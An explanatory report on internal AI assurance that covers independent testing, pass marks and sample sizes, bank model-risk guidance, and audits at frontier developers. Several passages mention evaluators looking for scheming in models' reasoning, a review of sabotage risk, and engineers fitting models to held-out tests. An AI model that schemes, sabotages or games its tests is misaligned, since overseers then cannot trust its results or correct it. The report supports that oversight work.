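# Internal AI assurance teams: testing models for fairness, robustness and privacy, and getting failures corrected

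## What an assurance function does, and the path of a failed test

Internal AI assurance is an organisation's testing of the AI models it builds, done by staff who took no part in building them. These staff form the assurance function. They check whether a model meets the organisation's requirements and report the result. The engineers who build, train and update the model are the model team, and they have to change it when a test fails.

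Each requirement concerns an attribute, a property the model must have, and three common ones are fairness, robustness and privacy. A fair model does not treat one group of people worse than another without good reason. A robust model keeps working acceptably when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by chance or because someone has tampered with them. A model protects privacy if nobody can use it to learn private facts about the people whose records it was trained on.

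The example here is an imaginary lender that uses a credit model to decide who gets a personal loan. The model, trained on the records of past borrowers, scores how likely each applicant is to repay. The lender approves applicants who score above a fixed cut-off and turns down the rest. A model team retrains the model from time to time, and an assurance function in another department tests each new version before release. The lender also employs lawyers and internal auditors.

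### What "assurance" means

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines it as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, a process or an organisation. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), sets out the accountants' version, in which an assurance engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject, criteria to judge it by, enough evidence of adequate quality, and a conclusion. At the lender, the model team is responsible for the model, the assurance function examines it, and the managers who decide on its release rely on the conclusion. The subject is the credit model, the criteria are the lender's requirements, and the evidence is a set of test results.

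The CDEI had mainly outside examiners in mind. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared internal and external evaluation after a public consultation. *Independent Evaluations* (2024) judged internal evaluation the more mature practice at that time and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material, but warned that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. In NTIA's view, how far an internal evaluation improves a system depends on how the results are shared inside the organisation and how much management cares about them.

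### Four activities that are easy to confuse

The lender's engineers test the credit model constantly while they build it. They try it on records it has not seen, compare it with alternatives and vary their assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this testing, which developers may do together with the model's users, as a core part of model development. The testing is meant to produce a model that works, so the engineers are free to change the tests as they learn.

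Assurance testers give up that freedom. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), strictly defines a test as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. An assurance function applies this definition by fixing a test family in advance. A test family is a set of tests that together measure one attribute, and each test has a pass mark, the value its result must reach. Two testers who run the same test on the same version of the credit model should then get the same result, and the lender can compare one version with the next. However, a fixed test will keep missing problems its designers did not think of.

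Red teaming looks for those things through exploratory adversarial testing, in which people try any means they can invent to make a system fail. A red-teamer at the lender might take a rejected application and keep altering the job title and address until the score jumps. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) comes nearest to a formal description. It describes adversarial testing as non-statistical, with testers tailoring inputs to provoke bad outputs, including failures that are very unlikely but severe. One success proves that a failure can happen but gives no estimate of how often. People use the term "red teaming" loosely, and NIST complains that some uses in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields.

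Finally, in an audit of the process, the lender's internal auditors would check whether the assurance function ran the tests that company policy requires, whether anyone recorded the failures, and who signed the release. They would not normally rerun the tests. The Federal Reserve likewise gives internal audit the role of evaluating whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, without duplicating the validators' work.

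"Audit" is also used more broadly, which causes much confusion. Raji and colleagues quote a definition from the engineering body IEEE that covers the conformance of software products as well as processes, and their own "internal algorithmic audit" includes a round of testing. The CDEI's "bias audit" examines a system's inputs and outputs, which makes it closer to assurance testing.

Many organisations assign these jobs according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets out in its *Statements of Position*, reissued in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the division. The first line runs the operation and owns its risks, the second line provides specialist monitoring and challenge, and the third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. The lender's model team belongs to the first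 line and its assurance function to the second. The IIA uses the word "assurance" mainly for the third line's work, so the same job title can mean different things in two companies.

### Where the practice comes from

Long before machine learning reached ordinary products, software engineers were separating the people who build a system from the people who check it, a practice they call independent verification and validation (IV&V). In NASA's *IV&V Overview*, the question for verification is "Are we building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Are we building the right product?"

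*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (US National Research Council, 1993) describes an "internal" form of independent checking, in which one company both writes and checks the software but the checkers report to a different level of management. IBM's Shuttle teams worked this way. US Air Force representatives told the Council's committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that findings took longer to arrive the further the checkers were from the developers. Both claims are practitioners' testimony, without a controlled comparison. The committee thought that the number of errors found was an incomplete measure of success, and that the greatest value lay in constant feedback between checkers and developers.

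Banks developed a similar practice to manage financial risk. US supervisors issued guidance on model risk in April 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The guidance led banks to have their models validated, generally before first use, by people able to challenge the developers. It covers statistical models like the lender's credit model, but the 2026 version excludes generative AI.

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance to design a procedure for auditing AI internally. They argued that outside auditors usually arrive after a product has already affected people and can see only its outputs. Employees can examine training data and unfinished models and act before launch.

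### The five stages of an internal algorithmic audit

Raji and colleagues propose a framework with five stages, each of which produces documents. They illustrate it with two invented clients: a photo booth company that wants a camera that fires when the customer smiles, and a client that wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, mostly without examining the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment.

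During mapping, the auditors interview engineers, list everyone involved in the project, chart how the components fit together and review the records of past versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the analysis identifies customers whose expressions the detector might misread, such as autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual.

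During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that should already exist. The two most important are a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it contains. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it, or they write it themselves. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

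In the testing stage, the auditors start with the risks that the failure analysis ranked highest. They produce test results and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity. In the tests, the booth's detector works less well for some under-represented groups.

In the reflection stage, auditors compare those results with the principles from the first stage. They draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers and write a summary report, supported by a file of all the earlier documents. The booth company might retrain its detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until a customer opts in, while development of the child abuse tool might stop.

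Both clients are fictional, so the paper offers a design but no evidence of how it performs. It also leaves two gaps that matter for getting failures corrected. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be, but they leave the answer to future standards. The five stages also end with a plan and a report, and do not include retesting the corrected system.

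### Measure and Manage in the NIST framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers more of what happens after a failed test. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing falls under measure, which calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both. It also asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, and any characteristics they will not or cannot measure. Fairness and privacy have their own entries. Robustness appears under safety, and security and resilience share a separate entry.

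NIST's Manage function begins once test results are available. The organisation decides whether to proceed with development or release, and ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available. It plans a response to each serious risk, which can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. It must then document any remaining risk for the people who buy or use the system. NIST sets no pass marks and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

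NIST is revising the framework, and its terminology is still changing. In August 2026 it published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) came with a request for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### One failure, from requirement to closure

NIST and Raji et al. each set out part of the route from a requirement to a corrected model, and together the parts form a complete route. Suppose a new version of the lender's credit model fails a fairness test that the assurance function runs before release.

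1. Requirement. The managers responsible for lending policy, advised by the lawyers, decide that women and men who apply should have similar approval rates, within a stated tolerance. A named manager signs the requirement document, which also gives the reason for the rule.

2. Test. The assurance function turns the requirement into a test family and writes a test specification: which data to use, what to calculate and where the pass mark lies. It does this before anyone has seen a result. It keeps the test data from the model team, because engineers who had that data could fit the model to it.

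3. Result. A tester runs the test, and the approval rate for women comes out too low. The test report identifies the exact version of the model, the data and the code, and it gives the result with its statistical uncertainty.

4. Confirmation. A second tester repeats the run and looks for faults in the test itself, such as mislabelled records or the wrong version of the model. The model team sees the evidence and can dispute it. The assurance function then writes a confirmation note that upholds the failure or withdraws it.

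5. Grading. The assurance function grades the failure for severity and agrees with the model team's manager on one person who will own it. The failure is now a finding, and it goes into a register of open findings.

6. Engineering and legal routes. The finding goes to the model team and the lawyers at the same time. The engineers look for the cause and write a correction plan together with the assurance function, much like the joint mitigation plan of Raji and colleagues. The lawyers write an opinion on what the failure obliges the lender to do, including whether earlier versions had the same fault and harmed real applicants. The engineers need that opinion early, since the lawyers may rule out a correction that would be technically easy.

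7. Correction. The model team changes the training data, the model or the way the lender uses the score, and produces a new version. A change record lists what the team altered and why.

8. Retest. The assurance function repeats the failed test on the new version. It also repeats the tests that the old version passed, because a correction can cause a regression, meaning that something which used to work now fails. A second test report records both sets of results.

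9. Closure. If the new version passes, the assurance function closes the finding with a record that links all the earlier documents. If it fails and the lender wants to release it anyway, a named manager has to sign a risk acceptance, and the finding stays open.

The order changes when the faulty version is already in use, because the lender keeps deciding real applications while the engineers work. Under Manage, NIST calls on organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for overriding or deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. The lender would therefore name someone who can switch off automatic decisions on the day the failure is confirmed and send applications to human loan officers until a corrected version passes.

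## How independent the testers are and what they can stop

To get a model corrected after it fails a test, the lender's testers will need a copy of the model, an engineer's time and a delay to the release, which the model team and its managers may not want to give. Whether the testers get them depends on their position in the company. That position is usually called "independence", which covers four arrangements that an organisation can set up separately: who the testers report to, who pays and promotes them, what data and models they can see, and whether they can block a release.

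Whoever the testers report to can tell them to drop a matter. If a lender's testers and model team both report to the head of lending, one person with a launch date to meet settles every dispute between them. The lender can avoid this by having the testers report to a chief risk officer, the executive responsible for controlling risk across the company.

Pay can undo the independence that a separate reporting line gives testers. Testers who report to the chief risk officer, but whose bonus rises with the volume of new loans, lose money each time they hold up a model. The hope of promotion has the same effect on a tester who wants to join the model team next year and needs its manager's good opinion.

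Limited access restricts what testers can find. If the lender's testers can only submit applications and read the scores, they can measure a gap in approval rates between women and men, but they cannot trace it to the training data.

The testers' power to block a release matters when they and the managers disagree. It is strongest where nobody can put a new version of the credit model into use without a tester's signature. Testers have the least power where they only send a report and the managers decide whether to act on it. A risk acceptance is an intermediate arrangement in which managers can overrule the testers, but a manager has to sign for the decision.

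A tester can have any one of the four without the others. An engineer on the model team sees everything but is independent in no other respect. An outside consultancy has its own management but depends on the lender for its next contract. A tester who must sign off on every release could stop any model, but would rarely find a reason to if the model team chose which results the tester saw.

### Effective challenge in the US bank guidance

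US bank supervisors combine these arrangements in the idea of "effective challenge", which appears in both versions of their guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 of 2011 and SR 26-2 of 2026. In the current version, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies define it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to make the challenge, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Under this definition, validators, as banks call people who test models that others built, do not provide effective challenge if nobody acts on their reports, even if the reports are excellent.

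The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. They suggested recognising influence by looking for a pattern of actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

| Arrangement | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve and others, 2026 |
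|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Separate lines can support independence, but actions and outcomes are the measure of it. Validators' superiors need enough stature to get problems fixed. | The quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. Roles should be clear, and banks should watch for conflicts of interest between developers and validators. |
| Pay and promotion | Banks can link validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are. | No advice on validators' pay. |
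| Access | The business unit that owns a model should give validators all the information they need. | No general rule for models that a bank builds itself. |
| Power to block | Risk-control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use. A model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or under very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them. | Challengers need the standing to bring about change. No express authority to restrict use. |

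The older text was already flexible about organisational structure, so the new sentence on it is less of a break than it looks. The older text treated independence as a way to get incentives right, and it let developers do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work and added its own checks. The greater change is the loss of detail on pay and on the authority to restrict a model, because a validator could have cited those provisions in a dispute.

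It is reasonable to judge validation by its rigour rather than by whom the validators report to, but rigour is harder for an outsider to check. A bank can set up a separate validation team that approves everything, and a small bank may have only a handful of staff who understand its models. However, an outsider can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging the rigour of a review takes someone who could have done the review. Pressure from a manager may also leave no trace in the file, because a validator who decides not to run an awkward test still produces a report that looks complete.

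The two versions also differ on using a model before its validation is finished. In 2011 the agencies allowed for cases where validation was not feasible, for example because data were scarce, and let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions subject to other controls, such as deadlines. The 2026 version's example is "an urgent business need". The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restrictions or closer monitoring. But the power to block a model exists to resist business pressure, so a bank gives up much of that power if it lets the people under pressure decide what is urgent.

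The agencies expect the current guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks only if their models expose them to significant risk. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and also agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. It does cover the kind of credit model the lender uses, but the lender may be too small for it to be relevant. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It announced that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative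 and agentic AI.

### The three lines at an AI company

The bank guidance leaves open where in a company to place the challengers, but the three lines model specifies this and applies to AI companies with some adjustment.

The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the models. Responsibility for risk rises with seniority, from a research project's leader to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The first line runs most of the evaluations and applies the remedies, such as further training or limits on who may use a model.

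The second line consists of risk managers and lawyers, ideally under a chief risk officer. A lawyer who writes an opinion on a failed fairness test is in the second line, but one who has the final say on whether the product complies is doing first-line work.

Internal audit, the third line, is separate from management and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. Most directors on that committee have other jobs and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so internal auditors give them a second source of information. A company does not have a third line just because its employees carry out audits like the one Raji and colleagues designed.

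Keeping an assurance team in the second line takes some effort, because testers need much the same skills as the model team and companies will often recruit them from it. A group that tests models for the research director and then helps to repair them has become part of the first line, whatever its title. Second-line staff also depend on the first line for information and may not notice what it has left out. When there are several layers of checking, staff in each may check less carefully because they believe another layer has already looked.

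### Internal audit at frontier developers

Many frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) commission outside tests of particular models, but there is little sign that anyone checks whether the company as a whole follows its own safety rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss what such a company could audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. They reason from auditing standards and published cases and did not observe an audit function at work in an AI company.

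Audits can be done at three levels. A model-level audit examines the model's behaviour and whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. It comes closest to the source of the risk, but it needs scarce specialists, delays releases the most, and goes out of date fastest as people find new ways round a model's safeguards. A system-level audit examines the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who may approve a release and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest and its findings last longest, but it can miss bad practice when the paperwork is good. The credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers still got in through known weaknesses that it had not patched.

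A company's own employees know how it works and can carry out audits inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. Staff who move from a safety team may also audit controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it may sell other services to the same client, and it has to take sensitive material off the premises or work without it. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive is responsible for the plan and brings in specialists. One of their examples is Anthropic, which paired its own analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models with a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive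 evidence directly.

It is harder to decide how often to audit in AI than in most industries. High-risk areas normally get an audit every year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit of a model would leave about two releases in three unexamined. They recommend annual audits for governance and other stable controls, and more frequent ones where risks change quickly or after a serious incident. A rapid review can deliver a limited opinion within six to eight weeks, and automated checks can monitor some system controls continuously. Every extra audit also takes time from the safety staff and engineers who answer the auditors' questions.

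Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. A frontier developer has reason to hesitate, because an auditor might ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and a thief could use a stolen copy without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four types by sensitivity. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows what the company intends. Procedural information shows how it has designed its controls. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether people follow those controls. Technical information includes weights, logs and test results, and without it an auditor can give no real assurance about a model.

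Developers can give testers limited access when full access is too risky. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research time-limited and rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two of its models so that Apollo could look for signs of scheming. Where even this is too risky, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they did not see.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's eighth commitment concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a company that signs must define, assign and document who is responsible for assessing whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. It must also report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose whether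 employees or outsiders make the assessment. The commitment gives assessors a route to the board, but it does not protect their pay or let them stop a release. The directors would have to use their own authority to do either.

### Keeping the tests from the model team

An information barrier limits what the model team can learn about the tests. The testers write or collect the test data and store it where the engineers cannot read it. The model team hands over a finished version, and the testers run it on their own systems, because the logs of a shared system would contain the test inputs. The managers who decide on release receive the scores, while the model team gets only a summary. The barrier restricts only the model team, so the testers can still have full access to the model.

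*Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report on a family of models, describes such an arrangement. During development, Google uses automated tests to guide each new version. It also uses other Gemini models to try to provoke unsafe or unhelpful answers, producing thousands of examples an hour, and uses the failures to improve its training data and tests. After training, a group outside the model development team runs "assurance evaluations" on held-out datasets. A governance body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews the scores and "informs release decisions".

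That account shows that there is a separate group with a barrier around its data, but not that the group or the council can refuse a release, since a body can inform a decision without having a vote on it. The account also leaves out how Google pays and promotes the testers.

People outside the company can see even less. On 2 April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had completed its assurance evaluations before releasing its latest Gemini model, and that a model card would follow. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that no card had appeared. The card is now on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, but for a time the public had only the company's statement that it had run the tests.

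Google DeepMind kept some of this separation in its later models. According to its February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), specialist teams outside the model development team carry out manual red teaming and pass "high-level findings" back to it. The model also met the child safety thresholds required for launch, which expert teams had developed. A required threshold is stronger than advice because a model that misses it should not launch, though the card leaves open who could grant an exception. The card's safety scores come from automated tests during development, and the specialists' work is summarized in a few sentences.

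Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons-related dangers, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Those testers work outside Google, so their involvement doesn't show whether an internal group still runs held-out tests. The February card is firmer evidence of internal separation, but only for red teaming.

A barrier gives managers a test result they can believe. If the lender's engineers had the test applications, they could adjust the credit model until it treated those applicants fairly, without making it any fairer to later ones. They could do this without meaning to cheat, because engineers who keep whichever change improves a score will fit a model to the test without noticing.

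Failures are harder to correct when engineers can't see the cases that failed. Suppose the lender's engineers learn only that the approval rate for women is too low. The cause might be how the model treats part-time work or short credit histories, or a coding error in one field of the application form. The engineers have to guess, retrain the model and wait for another test result. The Air Force representatives who praised independent checking of software complained of similar delays.

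Testers can give engineers more information about a failure without revealing the whole test. They can say which kinds of applicant account for the gap. They can write new examples of the same fault, separate from the held-out set, or run the engineers' diagnostic queries themselves and return only totals. They can also hand over the failed records and replace them in the test with fresh ones. Each option has a drawback. Detailed summaries reveal part of the test, new examples take testers time to write, and replacement records may be hard to find for a small group of applicants.

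The sensible rule for the lender is to keep the barrier strict until the testers confirm a failure, then relax it as far as the diagnosis requires and retest with new data. Keeping it strict throughout would protect the test but make the fault harder to find, and applicants benefit only if someone finds it.

### The OpenAI dismissals and the White House accord

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, bears on how secure internal testers are. The company announced the dismissals on 9 October 2026, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

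The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule against people it found inconvenient. The dispute is about how they handled information, not about an attempt to stop a release, so it is poor evidence on whether OpenAI's testers can block a model. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided on the penalty. Internal testers who work with outside evaluators are exposed to an employer with all three powers, even if they have a good reporting line and full access to the models.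 A company could reduce this exposure by agreeing in writing what its testers may tell an evaluator, and by requiring the board's consent before it dismisses a tester.

The other event is a promise to create more such teams. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

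According to the White House, six large companies accept that they should have both internal and external checks. Journalists and legislators can hold them to this public commitment, but it is voluntary, and a company can form a safety team without giving it access to unreleased models or any say over their release. The promise may change little at a company that already has such a team. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for the teams, so before the standards are due, the companies will have to decide whom the teams report to and what the teams can stop.

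## Turning an attribute into a test family with a pass mark

A tester who can hold up a release needs a rule for when to do it. "The model must be robust" is too vague, because two people can read the same results and disagree about whether the model passed. In NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*, practitioners first define their objectives, then derive requirements from them, and then choose methods that can show whether the system meets the objectives.

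### From a harm to a pass mark

Suppose the lender's managers want the credit model to be robust to small differences in how people fill in the application form. The testers first write down the harm and who bears it. The lender might refuse someone a loan only because they rounded their income or abbreviated their employer's name. The applicant bears most of this harm, while the lender loses one customer and may never find out.

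Companies tend to skip this step and rank harms by their consequences for the company. Organisations generally treat a risk as material if bad output would have reputational or legal consequences, though effects on safety and life opportunities also count, according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An applicant who accepts a wrong refusal causes the lender no reputational or legal trouble, so the testers have to record the harm to the applicant separately.

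The testers then choose to measure changes in decisions rather than scores. Almost any change to an application moves the score slightly, but that harms nobody unless the score crosses the cut-off.

The test population is the set of cases that the result should describe. Here it is all of last year's applications, including the refused ones and those that staff typed in during phone calls. A new product has no past cases, so *Resaro's Bias Audit*, which examined a tool for writing testimonials before a government agency released it, had to use a sample of prompts constructed to cover the expected uses.

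The metric turns the measurement into a number, in this case the share of applications whose decision changes after a harmless alteration. A familiar metric name can have more than one meaning, so the team has to choose which one to test. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, includes the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that a source supports an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. A chatbot that states a fee its documents never mention fails under the first meaning but passes under the second.

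The lender's managers decide that the model passes if its decisions change in at most 1% of applications. IMDA suggests choosing a pass mark by looking at how well people do the same job, how similar products perform, and how safe the previous version or the underlying model was. The previous version is usually the easiest comparison, but a pass mark based on it carries over whatever was wrong with the old model.

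For severe or illegal harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which allow no failures. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines this approach with a percentage threshold. It offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe responses to 95%, so an application that ran them all could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

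Finally, the testers write down whether a failure stops the release, who hears about it, and what counts as a faulty run that they may discard. They also limit reruns, because a model with a one-in-five chance of passing on each attempt has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

IMDA wants organisations to set the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the result. It allows later changes if they are documented and based on evidence, for example that another safeguard would catch the errors. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse when a launch date is near. The lender could apply a looser mark only from the next version onwards, and handle the current failure through a risk acceptance.

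### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the testers alter 300 applications and no decision changes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is just under 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, which is about 10% after 30 trials with no failures and about 0.1% after 3,000.

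IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but a perfect score on 50 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, which is high for a hard gate meant to stop illegal content. IMDA warns that an application that passes such a gate may still produce illegal content in unusual cases.

The formula above gives about 92,000 prompts for catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrongly put the number at approximately 10,000 in a guest article in the pilot report, and IMDA repeats that figure. With 10,000 prompts, testers would see at least one such failure only 63% of the time.

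The sample must also be large enough for good models to pass. Suppose the credit model's true rate of changed decisions is 0.5%, half the lender's limit. It has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so a test that allowed no failures would reject it nearly four times in five. To give this model an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%, the testers need about 2,000 applications and must allow a few failures among them. The lender has plenty of old applications, so it can easily run the larger test.

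### Three pass rules

The lender also runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and the lender requires at least 95% of the answers to be acceptable. The testers ask 300 questions and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit their result. They can compare the result with the pass mark in three common ways, which can lead to different verdicts. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

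| Acceptable answers out of 300 | 95% interval | Pass if the score is at least 95% | Pass only if the whole interval is above 95% | Fail only if the whole interval is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 (98%) | 95.7% to 99.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 288 (96%) | 93.1% to 97.7% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 282 (94%) | 90.7% to 96.2% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 273 (91%) | 87.2% to 93.7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

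The rule determines who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. If the whole interval must lie above the mark, the model team bears it, because a good chatbot can fail for lack of data. If a chatbot fails only when the whole interval lies below the mark, customers bear the risk. Comparing only the score with the mark ignores the uncertainty, and a chatbot whose true rate equals the mark passes about half the time.

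The rules also create different incentives. If the testers have to prove failure, a chatbot that answers 27 of 30 questions acceptably passes, because its interval of 74% to 97% includes the mark. The model team therefore benefits from small tests. If the whole interval must clear the mark, even 30 acceptable answers out of 30 are too few, and the smallest test that a perfect chatbot can pass has 73 questions. The model team then has a reason to help find more test data. A chatbot whose true rate is 97% needs about 800 questions for an 80% chance of passing, and one at 96% needs about 3,500.

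The lender should require the whole interval to clear the mark when testing for serious harms to people who have no say in the matter. The simple score is enough for a minor internal tool. Requiring proof of failure suits a weekly check on a live system, where testers would otherwise spend much of their time investigating random dips. That rule is poor for comparing groups, because the smallest groups have the widest intervals and would get the least protection. IMDA recommends calculating confidence intervals but lets the organisation choose the rule.

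### False alarms across many tests

A model that meets its requirement sometimes fails a test by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of such a false failure, 40 independent tests have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of producing at least one. The chance is somewhat lower when tests share data, because they tend to fail together. Even so, a model team that sees a false failure in nearly every release will soon stop taking failures seriously.

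The testers can require stronger evidence before counting a test as failed. If they divide the 5% by 40, so that each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, the chance of any false alarm across the set stays below 5%. But real faults then become harder to detect unless the testers use larger samples.

Alternatively, they can repeat each failed test on fresh data and confirm only the failures that recur. The false-alarm rate per test falls to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 tests falls to about 10%. This also misses more real faults, since a test that catches a given fault 90% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 81% of the time. For a hard gate, the lender should therefore investigate the first failure without waiting for a second.

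A team can also name in advance the few tests that can stop a release and use the others only for diagnosis. This works well as long as nobody moves a test between the two groups after seeing the results.

### Risk tiers

Few organisations can test every system this thoroughly, so many sort their systems into risk tiers. The UK government's framework for testing AI in public services, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), bases the initial tier on factors such as effect on legal rights, safety, scale of use and novelty of the technology. High-risk systems need exhaustive testing, possibly with an external audit before release, while low-risk systems can have lighter checks that still cover every relevant attribute.

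IMDA separates severity from likelihood. Severity depends on the field, on who is affected (including people who never use the system), and on what other systems are connected to it. Likelihood rises when the system acts without human review, accepts open-ended input, or produces more output than reviewers can check. Human review should therefore lower a tier only if reviewers have time to do it.

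A sensible division is to let a system's purpose determine which families it must face and let its tier determine how deeply. The lender might arrive at this:

| System | Tier | Families | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | High | Fairness, robustness, privacy | Thousands of cases, separate results for each group, whole interval above the mark |
| Customer chatbot | Medium | Fairness, robustness, privacy, accuracy | Several hundred questions per family, repeated runs, people checking a sample of the grades |
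| Tool that summarises staff meetings | Low | Privacy, accuracy | 30 to 50 prompts per topic, score compared with the mark |

The assurance function should assign the tier, because a model team can save itself weeks of work by describing its product as low-risk. It also has to review the tier when the use changes. If staff start using the meeting tool to summarise interviews with loan applicants, its errors can affect who gets a loan, so the tool also needs a family of fairness tests.

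### What AI Verify and the UK framework settle

An assurance team can take its list of attributes from a published catalogue such as AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022 and extended to generative AI in May 2025. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness, security and accountability. The AI Verify Foundation's toolkit documentation, *AIVT 2.0 Features*, lists 85 testable criteria under these principles, while the checks now in the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* add up to 106.

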